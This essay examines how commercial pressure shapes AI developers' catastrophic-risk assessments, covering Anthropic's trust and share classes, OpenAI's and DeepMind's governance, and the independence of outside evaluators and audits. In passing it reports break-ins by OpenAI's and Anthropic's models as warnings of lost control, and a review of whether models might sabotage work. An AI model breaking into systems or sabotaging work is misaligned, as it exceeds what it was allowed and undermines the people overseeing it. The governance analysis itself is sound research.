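AI developers would get very little feedback on a mistaken estimate of catastrophic risk. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 90% if the first is right and 99% if the second is. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right would, after such a decade, give the lower one only a 52% chance. By contrast, a rating agency that put the default risk of 1,000 similar bonds at 0.1% a year when it was really 1% would expect one default in the first year and see about ten.

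Smaller failures can supply some of the missing feedback. For every million departures in the 1980s, American airlines had about 3 accidents and reported 87 lesser incidents, and Rose could detect the effect of profits much more clearly in the incidents. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are similar warnings about the risk of losing control of AI. There are fewer warnings about biological weapons, because a novice who has got halfway to making a pathogen with a model's help may leave no public trace.

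Incident counts also depend on who reports them. Rose warned that safety-conscious airlines might report a larger share of their incidents than careless ones. Likewise, an AI company that searches its records for unauthorised actions and publishes what it finds could look more dangerous than a rival that never searched.

### Whether an AI developer pays for its failures

In June 2026, a government order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, much like a reactor forced to sit idle. If developers expect to lose sales whenever a model proves unsafe, they have a financial reason to prevent such failures. But the order was a single intervention, whereas reactor owners are under permanent supervision and know what could lead to a shutdown.

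A shutdown also has different consequences in the two industries. A reactor that restarts can sell its electricity as before, because one company's power is the same as another's. Customers of a disabled AI model may switch to a rival and stay there, which gives the developer more reason both to avoid failures and to hide them. Another difference is that Hausman studied owners running finished reactors of a known design, whereas frontier developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones. They may not learn from one model how to keep the next one safe.

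Even for nuclear reactors, the profit motive for safety weakens relative to the harm as accidents get worse, because an owner loses the full value of a month's lost output but has only limited liability for a disaster. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, examined how American nuclear liability law affects safety, at a time when the law required about $660 million in cover. AI developers have no such limit on their liability, but none of them could pay for the damage from a catastrophe either. Commercial incentives may therefore lead a company to prevent costly everyday failures without making it careful enough about extinction.

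Hausman's warning about plants near closure could apply to a developer running out of money. Investors were still willing to cover OpenAI's losses in late 2026, so it had future profits to protect. The danger would be greater if investors stopped covering those losses and the company had one last model to sell.

### Whether AI assessors can be independent

Judged by the Gujarat trial, the usual AI arrangement is worse than the one that produced false passes in 29% of audits, because the developer often tests its own model and usually chooses any outside testers. But the 29% rate can't be applied to AI assessments, because many AI researchers fear a catastrophe that could kill them too, while Gujarat's auditors had little personal stake in a plant's readings.

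Parts of the reform would carry over to AI. A government could choose an evaluator at random, pay it from a common fund and have a second team repeat a fifth of its tests without warning the first. Repeat testing would suit hacking tests best, because two teams with the same model, tools and computing budget should get similar results. The second team would need the developer to give it the right version of the model, a problem that engineers sampling a factory's chimney do not have.

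Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would be harder. In Gujarat, the engineers' readings provided a standard for judging the auditors. A second team can check an AI model's score on a test, but not a claim that the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. An evaluator paid to match another evaluator's estimate might learn to guess what the other would say.

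## Ownership rules and outside evaluators as protection against commercial pressure

In Gujarat, auditors became more honest after researchers changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work. AI developers have mostly relied on ownership rules that limit investors' power, and on outside evaluators who test models at the company's invitation. How well these measures protect an assessment from commercial pressure depends on whether they change who pays for it, who chooses the assessor or who decides whether to release the model.

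### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its safety policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with a model. Under Anthropic's policy, they share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anyone who wants to stop them usually has to act through the board, which can replace the chief executive, or the people who choose the board.

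Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allows its directors to put safety ahead of profit but does not require them to. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch article, explains that the status protects them from lawsuits by investors angry about a costly safety decision. The public has no matching right to sue over a reckless decision, because under Delaware law only shareholders can enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with the public interest. At a listed company, the stake they need to sue can be as high as $2 million. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024.

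Voting power matters more. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | What the holders vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public; the co-founders also own some | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company they own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
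| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The trust is the part of this structure most clearly designed to resist commercial pressure. According to Anthropic, its trustees hold no equity and do not share in the company's profits. They also choose their own successors. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out, citing the prospectus, that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions. For most releases, it could do so only by persuading or replacing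 directors, which takes time. The exception is when a risk report relies heavily on what rivals are doing, because the trust must approve that report.

Even the trust's majority on the board has been less secure than it sounds. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked whether the trust really elected most directors and answered "Kinda" (Kingston). Anthropic had announced in April 2026 that trust-appointed directors were now a majority. By October, one of the trust's four seats was empty, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive broke any tie. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would therefore have had the deciding vote if the board had split three to three over his own decision about a release.

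The trustees' expertise is also mostly outside AI safety. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the trust as a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees in October were the head of a global health charity, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. The trustees could still ask hard questions, but they would depend on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to judge whether a test was adequate.

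### The founders' power over the trust

The founders' Class F share does not vote on the trust's directors, but the founders can limit the trust in other ways. One of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board is a "designated" seat. If the trust tries to fill it, or to remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to a vote of employees. The founders' share normally decides who fills the board's other three seats. If the designated director sides with those three directors, they have a majority, and the trust cannot easily replace the designated director. This is probably what Mowshowitz means when he says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

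Before the share sale, the post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust on terms Anthropic had not published. Fortune (2026) reports on a paper that describes a similar power, under which a supermajority of investors can end the arrangement. loops found no such power in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust's agreement, which is not public. If the founders' 50.1% counts in that vote, investors could no longer reach a supermajority without them. The founders could then stop outside investors from abolishing the trust, but the two groups could still abolish it together.

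The founders' control depends on a majority of them agreeing. If they cannot, their share is voted in the same proportions as the public's shares. A serious dispute among the founders over whether a model is safe could let ordinary investors decide the election of three directors when insulation from those investors matters most. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

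Founder control also protects leaders from shareholders who want more caution. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters article, gives the example of Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Meta resisted activist shareholders over children's safety for years, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue. Anthropic's structure therefore helps only if the founders are more careful than their investors, which they may well be, though the structure does not ensure it.

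No public case shows the trust overruling Anthropic's executives on a release. The company has given up some revenue, for example by restricting Mythos Preview and by not building image and video generators. It says in its prospectus that it wanted to save its computing power for research and safety priorities. But executives could have made both decisions without any special structure, and a company short of chips might also skip image generators for commercial reasons.

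### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence

OpenAI gives a safety body more direct power than Anthropic does. Under the restructuring it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require stronger safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety matters, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits.

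When the restructuring took effect, the people with this power were largely supervising themselves, which weakened it as a check. All the foundation's directors except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release over management's objections. OpenAI paused training and delayed a model in 2026, but its executives publicly explained those decisions as the company's own.

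OpenAI's board has used its power against management at least once, and the attempt failed. On November 17, 2023, the non-profit's directors fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The dispute was not about a particular model, and its causes remain contested, but it is the best available evidence of what happens when a mission-driven board confronts a popular chief executive. The directors had the legal right to fire Altman but could not make hundreds of employees stay, many of whom were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

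The 2025 agreement could also change. A critic quoted by Fortune thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify it if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. Investors' influence would then have weakened the safeguard before any outside shareholder had voted.

Google DeepMind has no comparable body outside its parent's control. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of its shareholder votes, which protects them from other shareholders but gives DeepMind no independence from Alphabet. The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more autonomous legal structure before Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind's founders had also reportedly obtained a promise from Google in 2014 not to use their technology for military purposes. In 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons,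 in a statement co-written by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. That case was not about catastrophic risk, but it shows that a promise to a subsidiary gives little protection once the parent company or the subsidiary's own leaders change their minds.

Safe Superintelligence relied on avoiding customers. When it started in June 2024, its founders said that their business model kept safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". They announced no trust, foundation or outside body to enforce this. The plan survived one commercial test in 2025, when co-founder Ilya Sutskever reportedly turned down an offer from Meta to buy the company. But in an interview that November he said he might release AI earlier than planned, partly so that people could see what it could do. His reason may be sound, but one founder is still free to abandon the plan, and without a published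 framework outsiders cannot judge whether his assessment of the risk changed with his plans.

### What changed when Anthropic sold shares

Selling shares to the public reduced investors' formal power over Anthropic. Before the sale, holders of voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. After the sale, the founders' share could decide all three seats that the trust does not fill. The company warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect any vote and that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests.

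Investors seem willing to accept this. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some would value the shares less because of the company's public benefit status. But according to Jay Ritter's data, cited by Lichtenberg, technology companies with more than one class of shares since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Strong companies can more easily insist on founder control, so the comparison does not prove that such control helps, but it gives Anthropic little reason to fear that its structure alone will put investors off.

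Commercial pressure can affect a company without a shareholder vote. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI need to keep offering better models to justify their valuations. Each Anthropic co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth $19.9 billion at the offer price of $83. If delaying a model lowered the share price by 10%, each would lose about $2 billion on paper. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so each one's personal loss would be about $400 million. But a founder who hopes to do a great deal of good with the pledged money might care about the full $2 billion.

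Employees may feel this more strongly, because many have most of their wealth in the company's shares. They also have a formal role in disputes between the trust and the board. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the employees' share class as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Some employees joined out of concern about AI and would vote for caution even if it cost them money, but OpenAI's experience in 2023 makes it unsafe to assume that most would.

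*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that suppliers have also bought shares in Anthropic, with Google buying about $10 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on certain conditions, and its purchase halved that amount. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and has offered financing to help pay for it. A supplier without voting rights can still influence a company that needs its chips and loans, although neither firm is known to have pressed Anthropic over a safety decision.

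The first argument for the sale is the money it would raise. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. Its revenue and adjusted margin in the third quarter of 2026 implied costs of roughly $15 billion for the quarter, so the new money would cover almost two years of costs at that rate, even with no revenue. Its costs will rise as its computing contracts take effect, but a delay of a few months would not bankrupt it.

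The sale also made more information public. The prospectus describes many of the trust's powers, which critics had spent three years guessing at from blog posts and interviews. As a listed company, Anthropic must also report regularly to investors, though these reports would be less likely to reveal a danger to the public if investors did not expect it to affect the share price.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, and ABC News (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, both expected the sale to put more pressure on the company's governance. Only about two weeks have passed, so it is too early to tell whether they were right. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes the right test, which is whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. A delay in a good quarter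 would be little evidence that it does.

### Why evaluators depend on developers' goodwill

Outside evaluators need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give this access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator without access has no new results to publish, and may struggle to attract staff and donations. A company that disliked a report could reduce the evaluator's access without ending it, by offering a few days less next time or a lower limit on use, and blame the launch schedule.

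The developer may also have a say in what an outside evaluator publishes. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text, in return for access to sensitive information. Readers cannot tell what METR might have written without this condition, though it does not prove that OpenAI removed anything.

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five groups could evaluate a model whose risk is ambiguous, and two of them would call it dangerous. A developer that knows their methods can invite one of the other three and publish a sincere, reassuring report. If developers kept choosing this way for several years, the groups that worry less would gain more experience with new models and so look better qualified.

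Evaluators' funding raises a separate problem. METR says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access and computing credits from them. Much of its field depends instead on a small number of donors. Mills describes a "trust gap" caused by evaluators' close ties to the industry and by a shared pool of investors and funders. Dustin Moskovitz, for instance, was an early investor in Anthropic, and the foundation he finances has been one of the largest donors to AI safety research. Outsiders can reasonably ask whether such ties affect evaluations, even though a donor in this position may want frank evaluations more than anyone.

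Anthropic's share sale could make these ties much closer. At the offer price, the equity its co-founders have pledged to charity is worth about $112 billion, and the company has put another 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion, into its own Public Benefit Fund. If 1% of that total went to AI safety groups, they would receive about $1.8 billion. Many evaluators could then depend on funding from people whose wealth came from a company they were supposed to evaluate, and a finding that hurt its share price might shrink their next grant.

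### Anthropic's rules for external reviewers

Anthropic's policy addresses several of these problems. Anthropic must choose reviewers with experience in testing for dangerous capabilities, consult the board and get the trust's approval. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic says it should not use teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The rules do not mention donors, so a group could qualify even if most of its money came from Anthropic shareholders.

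Reviewers receive the risk report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. They assess whether it contains enough information, whether the reasoning is sound and whether the public redactions hide anything important to a disagreement. They must keep trade secrets and security matters confidential, but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

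The main limitation is timing. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved it by then. A critical review could therefore appear up to 37 days after the board received the report, by which time customers may already be using the model. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

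Few reports must be reviewed, because a review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research and its redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that the redactions are that serious. The trust can also demand a review of any report, in public or in private, which may be its most useful power over risk assessments. The trust can use this power without any director's vote, and trustees without technical training could use it to get an expert opinion.

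In 2025, METR reviewed an earlier pilot report in which Anthropic assessed whether its models might sabotage important work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the argument. Readers learned where the reasoning was weak, but Anthropic had released the model months before, so the review could not have affected the decision to release it.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance with the policy. The review covers whether staff followed the policy's main procedures, not whether their conclusions were right, so a company could pass with a badly mistaken risk estimate if the required people had signed the report.

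### Compulsory audits and embedded evaluators

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The state adopted the law in July 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first such state law in the US. Developers will no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny by refusing access altogether. But if they can choose and pay their auditors, as companies do for financial audits, the auditors will still have a reason to please them.

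Annual audits are also poorly suited to the pace of releases. Anthropic put three versions of Claude Fable on general sale between June and November 2026, so an annual auditor might not examine a model until its successor had replaced it. An audit could still find lasting problems, such as an understaffed safety team or tests that always end when a launch is due.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, would be better placed to follow individual models. Anthropic seems ready to allow them. They could study models during training, before a launch date put pressure on anyone, and see how managers responded to a worrying result. The American nuclear regulator similarly stations inspectors at power plants. It limits how long they stay at one plant because people who work together for years may become reluctant to criticise each other. But nuclear inspectors work for a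 regulator that can close the plant, while evaluators invited by a company can lose access if it changes its mind.

| Arrangement | Who pays the evaluator? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who decides on the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tests before release | Donors, a government or the developer | Usually the developer | The developer |
| Anthropic's external review | Not specified in its policy | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Usually Anthropic's chief executive and the officer |
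| Illinois audits from 2028 | The developer, if they work like financial audits | The developer, if they work like financial audits | The developer |
| Embedded evaluators | Not settled | Not settled | The developer, unless a law gives others a veto |

Anthropic could strengthen its arrangement without waiting for a law. The trust already has to approve external reviewers, and its members have no financial stake in the company. If the trust chose the reviewers, paid them from a fixed cash budget and received their report before the chief executive decided on a release, Anthropic's managers would no longer control who the reviewers are or how they are paid. The chief executive could still overrule the reviewers, but would know that the people who appoint most of the board had read the same report.
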